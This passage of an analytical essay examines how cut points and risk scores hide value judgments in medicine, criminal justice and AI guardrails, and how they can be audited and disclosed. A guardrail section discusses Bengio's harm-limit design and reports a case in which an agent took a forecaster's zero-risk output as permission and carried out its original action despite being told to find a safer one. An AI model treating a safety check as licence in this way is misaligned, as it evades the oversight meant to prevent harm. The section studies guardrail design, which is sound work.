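- The system sets the cut point from the patient's own attitude to risk, without the doctor's judgment.
- The doctor sees the probability as well as the recommendation, and decides in light of what the patient wants.

The commentary favours giving the doctor the probability. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also favoured this, and they rejected arrangements that left the doctor out.

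Suppose two patients agree that each has a 12% chance of cancer. One thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, which means a cut point of 5%, so she should have the biopsy. The other thinks it is four times as bad, which means a cut point of 20%, so he should wait. If somebody else fixed the cut point at 10%, both would have the biopsy, even though his own values favor waiting.

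Examples from Stanford HAI show how easily people misjudge a cut point. The institute mentions 80% as a standard threshold for cancer and 90% for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the cut point rule, 80% makes sense only if needless follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and few patients would agree. The cut point for the ovarian tumours discussed earlier was about 6%. The 80% is only an illustration, but a programmer could easily pick a similar number because it sounds like strong evidence.

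Asking patients is also harder than it looks. The proposed questionnaire would ask whether they would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. Both patients in the example might say yes, since both think a missed cancer is worse, so their answers would not show that one ratio is 19 and the other four. If the system sets the cut point, its designers must decide how to convert "strongly agree" into a number, which is a new hidden value judgment. A doctor can ask the patient follow-up questions, but may also substitute a personal view of what is worth the risk.

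*Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues, more hopefully, that AI offers a chance to state values that doctors have often left unspoken. That is true of the cut point but less true of the outcome the system predicts. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that most algorithms for choosing treatments maximize life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. If the system has estimated only survival, changing the cut point can't bring pain into the decision.

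### A limit on the chance of harm from AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a similar division for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. A separate model would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and a "guardrail" would block the action if that chance was above a limit.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses how a model can estimate the risk of harm when it does not know which theory of the world is true. The model can average the theories' forecasts of harm, weighting each theory by how well the evidence supports it, but the average may be too low if the true theory has little weight. The paper therefore considers using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of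 itself and all likelier theories.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under a theory with a weight of 70%, a 10% chance under a theory with a weight of 25%, and a 60% chance under a theory with a weight of 5%. The limit on the chance of harm is 20%.

| Method | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the theories | 6.2% | Allow |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α = 0.2 | 10% | Allow |
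| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α = 0.04 | 60% | Block |

The evidence and the limit are the same in every row, so caution can enter twice, through α and through the limit. The same thing happened when the modeller doubled the low estimates for a hospital that already had a cautious cut point. But α is at least disclosed, and it has a statistical meaning. If α is small enough, the estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, with a stated level of confidence, provided that the true theory was among those considered.

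The researchers tested the idea in a simulated game with ten options, where too large a payoff caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. The results show this trade-off but don't determine the right balance. They also show that a limit on each action can be misleading. A 10% risk sounds tolerable for one action, but if it is repeated on each of the 25 turns of a full game, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

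Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a fuller design in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Scientist AI that would estimate whether statements are true without pursuing goals of its own. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", and training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a model that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by a lack of data. The design also lacks a finished method for preparing the training data.

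This version limits both the risk of each answer and the total risk over the whole period of use, which addresses the problem of small risks adding up. The researchers call the choice of harmful event "a normative decision" that humans should make, and say that they do not resolve whether designers have chosen the right one. People must also specify the acceptable total risk.

Even the unit of the limit involves a value judgment. The guardrail measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm:

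increase = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

where p₁ is the chance of harm if the system gives the answer and p₀ is the chance if it withholds it. Suppose the limit is 0.69, which means doubling the odds. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% has an increase of 1.10, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 10% to 15% has an increase of 0.46, so it goes through, although it adds 25 times as many cases of harm. A relative limit might suit disasters that should almost never happen. Someone who wanted to prevent as many injuries as possible would choose a different unit.

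The design also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe option, which would be false if someone asked how to treat a poisoned child. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

The guardrail needs probabilities that do not depend on how the question is asked. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current leading language models meet this requirement without special training. Suppose a model puts the chance that an email causes harm at 5%. When asked in steps, it gives a 10% chance that the email reaches a stranger, an 80% chance of harm if it does, and a 1% chance of harm if it doesn't. Those answers imply 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 8.9%. If the limit were 7%, the agent would send the email based on the direct answer but not based on the stepwise ones.

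AI agents can misuse a forecast as well. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* describes a case from November 2026 in which an agent was about to file an appeal to restore a video. A risk forecaster returned a risk of zero to the agent, along with an instruction to come up with a safer action. The agent took the zero as confirmation that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead with its original plan. A guardrail that can block the action does not depend on how the agent interprets the forecast.

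Bengio now believes the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in April. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as Bengio believes, or ready in time to matter. Bengio also told Fortune (2026) that a technical solution is not enough, because people could misuse even a safe method for political ends. LawZero has appointed a board to help with such decisions, but any limit the board chose would still be a value judgment made on behalf of everyone the system affects.

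### Passing values to the modellers

Users could tell modellers which values to apply, instead of trying to keep values out of the modelling. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) discusses two such proposals by other philosophers. Wendy Parker proposes that users give scientists a brief that includes which errors the users most want to avoid. S. Andrew Schroeder proposes that scientists ask the public for its values and work with those.

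Winsberg thinks neither proposal is practical, because values are too detailed to convey to someone else. Suppose you ask an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives, and add that you would rather be safe than quick. The expert still does not know how much risk you would accept, and you must accept some to cross a road at all.

Researchers who modelled the effects of a minimum price for alcohol in South Africa divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. Ten groups would have shown whether the policy took money from the poorest tenth in particular. Winsberg suggests that someone who cares most about poverty would want ten groups, while someone who cares most about the lives saved might want five, to avoid distracting people from the policy's benefits. A model contains many such choices, and a brief could not anticipate them all. The example is a little unfair, though,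 because choosing five groups for that reason comes close to hiding a result, and the modellers could report both breakdowns.

The objection is much weaker for a cut point, which needs only one ratio. A hospital can tell its modellers that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and they can apply that exactly. The ratio must be specific to a decision, but nobody has to write down all their values to choose one.

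For choices that cannot be expressed as a ratio, Winsberg cautiously favours involving the public in the modelling decisions themselves. The modellers would have to explain the options, and they would find it hard to keep their own preferences out of the explanation. It is also unclear whose view should prevail if the public and the modellers disagree.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission received more than 100 public comments, mostly hostile, on a planned risk score between 2017 and 2019 (Pruss 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). After critics objected to the use of arrest data, the commission changed what the score predicted from rearrest to reconviction. The public therefore influenced a choice that no judge could have corrected later by moving a cut point.

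But the commission also removed most of the information from the output. An early version showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's. In the final version, a judge sees only "Additional Information" if the risk of reoffending is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" prompts the judge to order a fuller report on the defendant, but doesn't show whether the risk is low or high.

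### What judges do with the scores

Pruss interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a non-thing", and even strong supporters of risk scores criticised it. The commission also analysed the tool's effect on sentences and found none. Pruss blames the changes to the tool, poor communication with judges, and differences in how counties use the fuller reports more than a general distrust of algorithms.

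Judges elsewhere use scores more, but selectively. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about pretrial decisions. One said scores were most useful when there was no time to read the file. Another paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. A third disregarded the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

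Supporters of separation should want decisions like these last two, because the judge used information or values that the score left out. Pruss cites a similar finding from Virginia, where following a risk score would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from it.

Other uses are harder to defend. Some judges in Esthappan's study cited a score when it gave them political cover and dismissed it when it did not. One admitted using a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Judges also feared appearing in the news if someone they released went on to hurt people, but nobody held them to account for detaining someone harmless. After a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime, judges in another study Esthappan cites became more likely to impose harsher conditions on other defendants than the scores suggested.

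Such pressure changes the cut point without anyone announcing it. Suppose a judge believes that wrongly releasing a defendant is four times as bad as wrongly detaining one, which implies a cut point of 20%. If fear of the newspapers makes a wrongful release feel twice as bad, the ratio becomes eight and the cut point falls to 11%. A person left to do the weighing may therefore consider more than what matters to the defendant and the public.

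Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider evidence and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little research on when overriding them improves a decision. In one national survey (cited by Esthappan), 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. Both findings can be true if the recommendations judges follow mostly match what they would have decided anyway.

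Judges also have reasons for caution. Studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few studies of risk scores in criminal justice report calibration. This is a serious gap for any design that leaves the weighing to people, because even a carefully chosen cut point can lead to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong.

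### Outcomes that the user cannot separate

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, and the judge is fair and has plenty of time. Two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest. The first has a 29% chance of an arrest for a minor offence and a 1% chance of one for violence. The second has a 15% chance of each. If the judge considers a violent offence 20 times as bad as a minor one, the expected harm is 0.29 + 0.20 = 0.49 for the first defendant and 0.15 + 3.00 = 3.15 for the second. But the judge sees 30% for both, and both will fall on the same side of any cut point.

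Bengio's guardrail has the same limitation. Harm in that design is a yes-or-no event, so if designers define it as death or a large financial loss, both count equally. A user who would accept some risk to money but none to life cannot express this by changing the probability limit. The designers would have to define separate events and set a limit for each.

The PSA leaves some of the weighing to judges by giving separate results for missed hearings, arrests and violence. But the violence result is only a flag, and the developers chose its threshold. Reporting a probability for every kind of outcome would let judges do much more of the weighing. It would also give them more to read in hearings that usually last a few minutes, and some judges already turn straight to the score because they have no time to read the file.

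## How hidden value judgments can be audited

A judge who sees a 30% risk of arrest can't tell how much of it is a risk of violence, but someone with the underlying records could work it out. An audit for value judgments examines every choice behind a score in this way. Its five steps need different kinds of access.

| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| List the choices and the reasonable alternatives to each | Documentation, and developers willing to answer questions |
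| Rebuild the score with other targets, features and groupings, and count the people whose treatment changes | Individual records with features and several outcomes, and the training method |
| Infer the cost ratio from the cut point | Scores, later outcomes, and what staff did in each case |
| Compare decisions across equally accurate models | The same records as for rebuilding |
| Ask affected people and officials whether they accept the judgments | The results so far, in plain language |

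Few auditors get all of this access. ProPublica did not have the COMPAS formula, so it could compare errors but not retrain the model. Obermeyer's team had the data to change the target from cost to illness.

Even a bare log of decisions can show auditors where to look. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI systems help decide whether Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, will approve a treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The log can't show whether the AI misread those requests or applied a stricter standard. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denials, and a digital rights group had to sue to get the records.

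### Listing the choices

An audit should list the score's target and time period, the cases in the training data, the features, the penalty for errors, any rule for combining scores, the cut point and the display. An alternative to any of these choices is reasonable if informed people defend it and the evidence doesn't rule it out. Auditors can look for alternatives in rival definitions, earlier versions of the same score, other jurisdictions and complaints. The seven liver charities, for example, had already identified the five-year limit in the transplant score.

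A person's risk category can depend on which of several defensible tools an official uses. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, cite the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, in which one tool rated a man at high risk of another sexual offence and a second rated him as average. They propose that developers document every reasonable choice and rerun the score under all the combinations to see how much one person's result changes. For example, three targets, four sets of features, two ways of grouping people and three cut points make 72 versions. If a defendant's estimate ranges from 5% to 25% across them, a single figure of 12% would hide that range.

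Greene and colleagues say this gives only a lower bound on the inconsistency, since nobody can list every choice. They also doubt that a society whose members disagree about justice should expect to eliminate the inconsistency.

### Counting the people whose treatment changes

Suppose a hospital rebuilds its sepsis alert with a different definition of sepsis. Both versions flag 200 of 1,000 patients, so the workload is the same and a summary would show no difference. But only 150 patients are on both lists, so 50 have lost the alert and 50 have gained it. The auditor should report both numbers and describe these patients.

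Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because retraining the original model on a fresh sample of the same records would move a few patients near the cut point to the other side by chance. An auditor needs to count these chance moves as a baseline. If retraining alone moves 90 patients, the 100 changes are little evidence that the definition matters.

An auditor who can run the model but has no training data can change one entry in a record and see how the score changes. The Allegheny auditors did this with treatment histories. The method can test features but not targets, because testing another target requires training another model.

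### Inferring the cost ratio

Suppose nobody at the hospital can explain the alert's cut point. An auditor looks up the patients who scored just above it and finds that 8% had sepsis. Alerts for these patients produce 92 false alarms for every 8 cases caught. Applying the cut point rule in reverse shows that the hospital is treating a miss as at least 92/8, or 11.5, times as bad as a false alarm. In general, this ratio is at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of people just above the cut point who have the outcome.

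The patients just below the cut point give an upper limit. If 7% of them had sepsis, not issuing an alert makes sense only if a miss is at most 93/7, or 13.3, times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital is acting as if the ratio were between 11.5 and 13.3.

The calculation should use only people near the cut point. In the hospital's original table, 30% of all patients above a cut point of 10% had sepsis. Putting 30% into the formula gives a ratio of 2.3, but the cut point implies a ratio of 9.

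The inference can fail in several ways.

Poor calibration changes the value judgment that a cut point implies. If an alert fires at a score of 8% but only 4% of patients with that score have sepsis, using the alert implies that a miss is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm, although whoever chose the cut point may have meant 11.5 times. Calibration can also differ between groups. If the 8% is an average of 5% in one group and 11% in another, the same cut point implies a ratio of 19 for the first group and about 8 for the second. The alert can also distort the observed sepsis rate. If it leads to treatment that prevents a quarter of cases, an observed rate of 8% would have been 10.7% without the alert, and the implied ratio falls to 8.4.

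A team of nurses that can see only 40 patients a day may set the cut point wherever the 40 places run out. Helping people with an 8% risk still suggests a ratio of at least 11.5, provided the nurses had no better use for their time. But turning away people with a 7% risk no longer shows that anyone thought them not worth helping, so the cut point no longer puts an upper limit on the ratio. The value judgment to examine is then how much to spend on nursing.

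The cut point reflects the designers' policy, but staff may ignore the score and apply their own. If clinicians act only when they think the risk is above 15%, they are treating a missed case as about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor should calculate this ratio from what staff did, as far as the records allow.

**An intervention that does not help everyone equally.** The figure of 11.5 assumes that acting prevents all the harm of a miss. If it prevents only a share e of that harm, the ratio must be at least

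(1 − p) / (p × e).

When p is 8%, the minimum ratio is 14.4 for patients in whom early treatment prevents 80% of the harm, and 57.5 for patients in whom it prevents 20%. For patients whom treatment can't help, no ratio justifies the alert.

Because of these problems, an inferred ratio describes the trade-off a policy makes in effect, which may not match what anyone believes. It is most useful for questioning the people in charge about that trade-off.

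### Decision curve analysis

An auditor who doesn't know the right cost ratio can still compare models across a range of ratios. This is the purpose of decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. For each possible cut point t, it calculates a net benefit:

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N,

where TP and FP are again the cases caught and the false alarms, and N is the number of people. By the cut point rule, t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a miss, or 1/9 at a cut point of 10%.

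Suppose the invented hospital considers a rival model, also calibrated, for the same 1,000 patients. It gives 400 patients a risk of 0.5%, 200 a risk of 3%, 320 a risk of 15% and 80 a risk of 30%. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients. The last column shows the net benefit of raising an alert for everyone, without a model. Never raising an alert has a net benefit of 0.

| Cost ratio | Cut point | Original model | Rival model | Alert for everyone |
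|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 66.3 | 67.3 | 61.2 |
| 24 | 4% | 57.3 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 44.4 | 35.6 | −22.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.0 | −840.0 |

The figure of 44.4 means the original model is as useful as one that catches 44.4 cases with no false alarms. Plotting each column against the cut point gives the two models' decision curves, which cross at a ratio of about 16. The original model has the higher AUC (0.86 against 0.81), but a hospital that considers a miss 24 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the rival.

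People can agree on a model without agreeing on a ratio if its net benefit curve is highest across the whole range of ratios that anyone would defend. If the curves cross inside that range, choosing a model is a value judgment. Someone also has to decide which range to plot, and a chart that stopped at a ratio of 9 would have made the rival model look useless. Net benefit combines everyone's errors, so the auditor has to draw a separate curve for each group to see whether one has most of the false alarms.

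### Equally accurate models that disagree

The clearest evidence that a score contains a choice is an equally accurate model that treats someone differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how often this happens with RisCanvi, a score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk that the person will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release, and it informs decisions about parole and prison conditions.

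The researchers collected records of 17,542 releases and searched for simple models that add up points. They kept 78 that came within one percentage point of the best result in training and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Then they tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

All 78 models gave the same verdict for nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. This is high agreement, because if 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, the average pair could in theory disagree about as many as 46% of them. The models also used very different points, so they mostly reached the same verdicts in different ways. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement. They suggest that their extra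 requirements, including one that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a prisoner's score, may have narrowed the range of possible models.

At least one model still gave a different result for about 30% of prisoners, mostly people close to the cut point. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. In November Castillo (2026) publicised the work under the heading "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The next table applies the reported error rates to 1,000 releases, of which 290 end in a return to prison.

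| Method | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 37 | 244 |
| One new model, built without the search for equal error rates (average of ten) | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 197 | 90 |

Compared with the single new model, the lowest-risk rule wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more who return to prison, so it is better only if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful flag. That ratio is the lowest of the published estimates that Chouldechova mentions. Compared with RisCanvi as now used, the rule is better if a miss is even slightly worse than a wrongful flag.

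Singh and Castillo also report that the lowest-risk rule has higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random or taking the highest score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of returning prisoners whom a method flags and the share of the others whom it clears. When 29% of people return, this measure counts a miss as about 2.4 times (71/29) as bad as a wrongful flag. Someone who considered a miss five times as bad would rank the single new model above the lowest-risk rule.

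The researchers defend the rule openly on moral and legal grounds. Criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in favour of the defendant. An inflated score harms the prisoner, who usually can't see or contest the formula, so the rule works like an automatic appeal. The researchers accept that the rule reduces public safety.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that doubt should favour the prisoner over a possible future victim, which no data about the 78 models could establish. In a programme that offers extra care, the same rule would deny help whenever a single model classified a patient as healthy. Singh and Castillo limit their case to punitive decisions for this reason. The rule's effect also depends on the number of models, as the "any objection" rule for online posts depended on the number of labellers. The rule flags a prisoner only if all 78 models do, so adding a 79th can lower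 scores but never raise them.

### Asking the people affected

Once the auditor has expressed a cut point as a trade-off, people can say whether they accept it. The hospital could tell patients that, near the cut point, catching one case of sepsis means 11 or 12 false alarms, with blood tests and perhaps antibiotics for people who don't need them. It should also ask how many false alarms would have to be avoided to justify missing one case, because wording affects answers. Someone who accepts 11.5 false alarms to catch one case, and would accept one missed case to avoid 15 false alarms, considers a missed case as bad as somewhere between 11.5 and 15 false alarms. Someone who would accept a missed case to avoid only eight false alarms thinks the cut point is too low.

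The auditor should ask officials for their ratio before showing them the inferred one, because officials who see the inferred ratio first can simply endorse it. If they say five and the cut point implies 11.5, they have to change their answer or the cut point, or explain which of the failures above accounts for the gap.

It also matters who answers the survey. Any hospital patient could suffer either error, but in the Catalan case prisoners bear one and victims the other, and a survey of the general public might include few of either. Answers may also differ between places. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School is running a project to compare language models' medical decisions with those of communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, according to the school's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*.

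### Value labels for clinical AI

Most hospitals and patients will never carry out an audit, so some researchers want developers to supply audit results with their products. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) proposes a "Values In the Model" label. Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

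The paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. An AI system set up for a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends a scan, while one set up for an insurer recommends waiting. Both answers are medically defensible. To fill in the label, testers would run a system on a library of cases in which values conflict and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. The label might report that a system leans towards aggressive treatment, or that its choices match those of most insurers more often than those of most patients. Developers would also have to disclose any leaning they built in deliberately.

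Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, collected the first data for such labels. Four language models each recommended treatment for two patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort, and rated how aggressive their advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, such as quality of life over length of life, every model acknowledged it every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. A model's statement that it has considered a patient's wishes is therefore poor evidence that those wishes changed the advice.

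These numbers are too rough to print on a product label because they come from two patients, one run per condition, and models rating themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient, so a label would need separate entries for different fields of medicine. Newer models have replaced the ones Basu tested, and testers would have to repeat the work for every version.

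An ordinary risk score could have a much simpler label, because its behaviour is fixed. The label for the invented hospital's score might read: "This score predicts sepsis under the research definition. It alerts above 8%, which treats one missed case as at least 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm."

### What the law makes developers disclose

American rules already require part of this but are about to require less. ONC (2024), the federal office that sets standards for health records software, revised its requirements for decision aids in January 2024. Since January 2025, developers have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic. These include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer maintains it. The requirement covers tools that developers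 supply as part of certified records software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

A hospital could use the facts that Nonalgorithmic lists to question the target and the training data. But the list omits the cut point, the reason for it, and the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives, so a developer could comply and still leave the most important judgment about errors unstated.

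In October 2026 the office finalised a rule that removes the requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit agency. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators are responsible for the safety of algorithms. Most public comments on this part of the rule opposed it, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and monitor software.

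The critics have the better argument. The committee that chooses a sepsis alert has time to question its definition of sepsis, even if a doctor on a night shift does not. Clinicians interviewed for *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* also asked for clear documentation of how developers had derived and tested a score. But the office is right that publishing facts is not enough. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, which describes an earlier one-page label, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill on how hard it is to make public information intelligible to the people who need it. From 28 December, hospitals that want the 31 facts will have to ask for them in their contracts.

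The European Union's AI Act requires more, but its requirements apply later. It classifies scores for reoffending as high-risk, along with many other uses in justice and public services. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. They must also record what they assume their data measure, for example that spending represents need. The Act does not explicitly require them to state a cost ratio. The full documentation is for regulators, while the organisations that use a system get instructions that describe its purpose, accuracy and limits.

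These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as criminal justice, but left the duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. It will therefore be at least another year before the Act obliges anyone to document why the cut points in RisCanvi, used in Catalonia's prisons, are where they are.

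### The auditor's own values

An audit can show that a hospital treats a miss as at least 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and which patients would be treated differently at a ratio of five. But it can't show which ratio is right. Majority agreement can't show that either, since a majority may accept a ratio because most of the false alarms fall on other people.

Auditors also bring their own values. They must decide which alternatives are reasonable, and an auditor who never thinks of quality of life will not notice that a transplant score omits it. Counting the people whose treatment changes gives each change the same weight, although losing a place on a transplant list is far worse than having an extra blood test. Singh and Castillo took a side in the dispute over COMPAS by looking only at models with similar error rates across groups. Someone who cared more about calibration would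 have chosen different models and perhaps found that different prisoners' risk scores were in doubt.

A company that pays for its own audit can choose alternatives that barely differ from its product, then report that almost no one would be treated differently. AI agents make it easy to rebuild a score hundreds of times, and so to find the comparison that looks best. One safeguard is to publish the list of alternatives and measures before running any tests, and to let people harmed by either kind of error add to it. In Catalonia, that would mean asking prisoners' lawyers and victims' groups which models they want tested.
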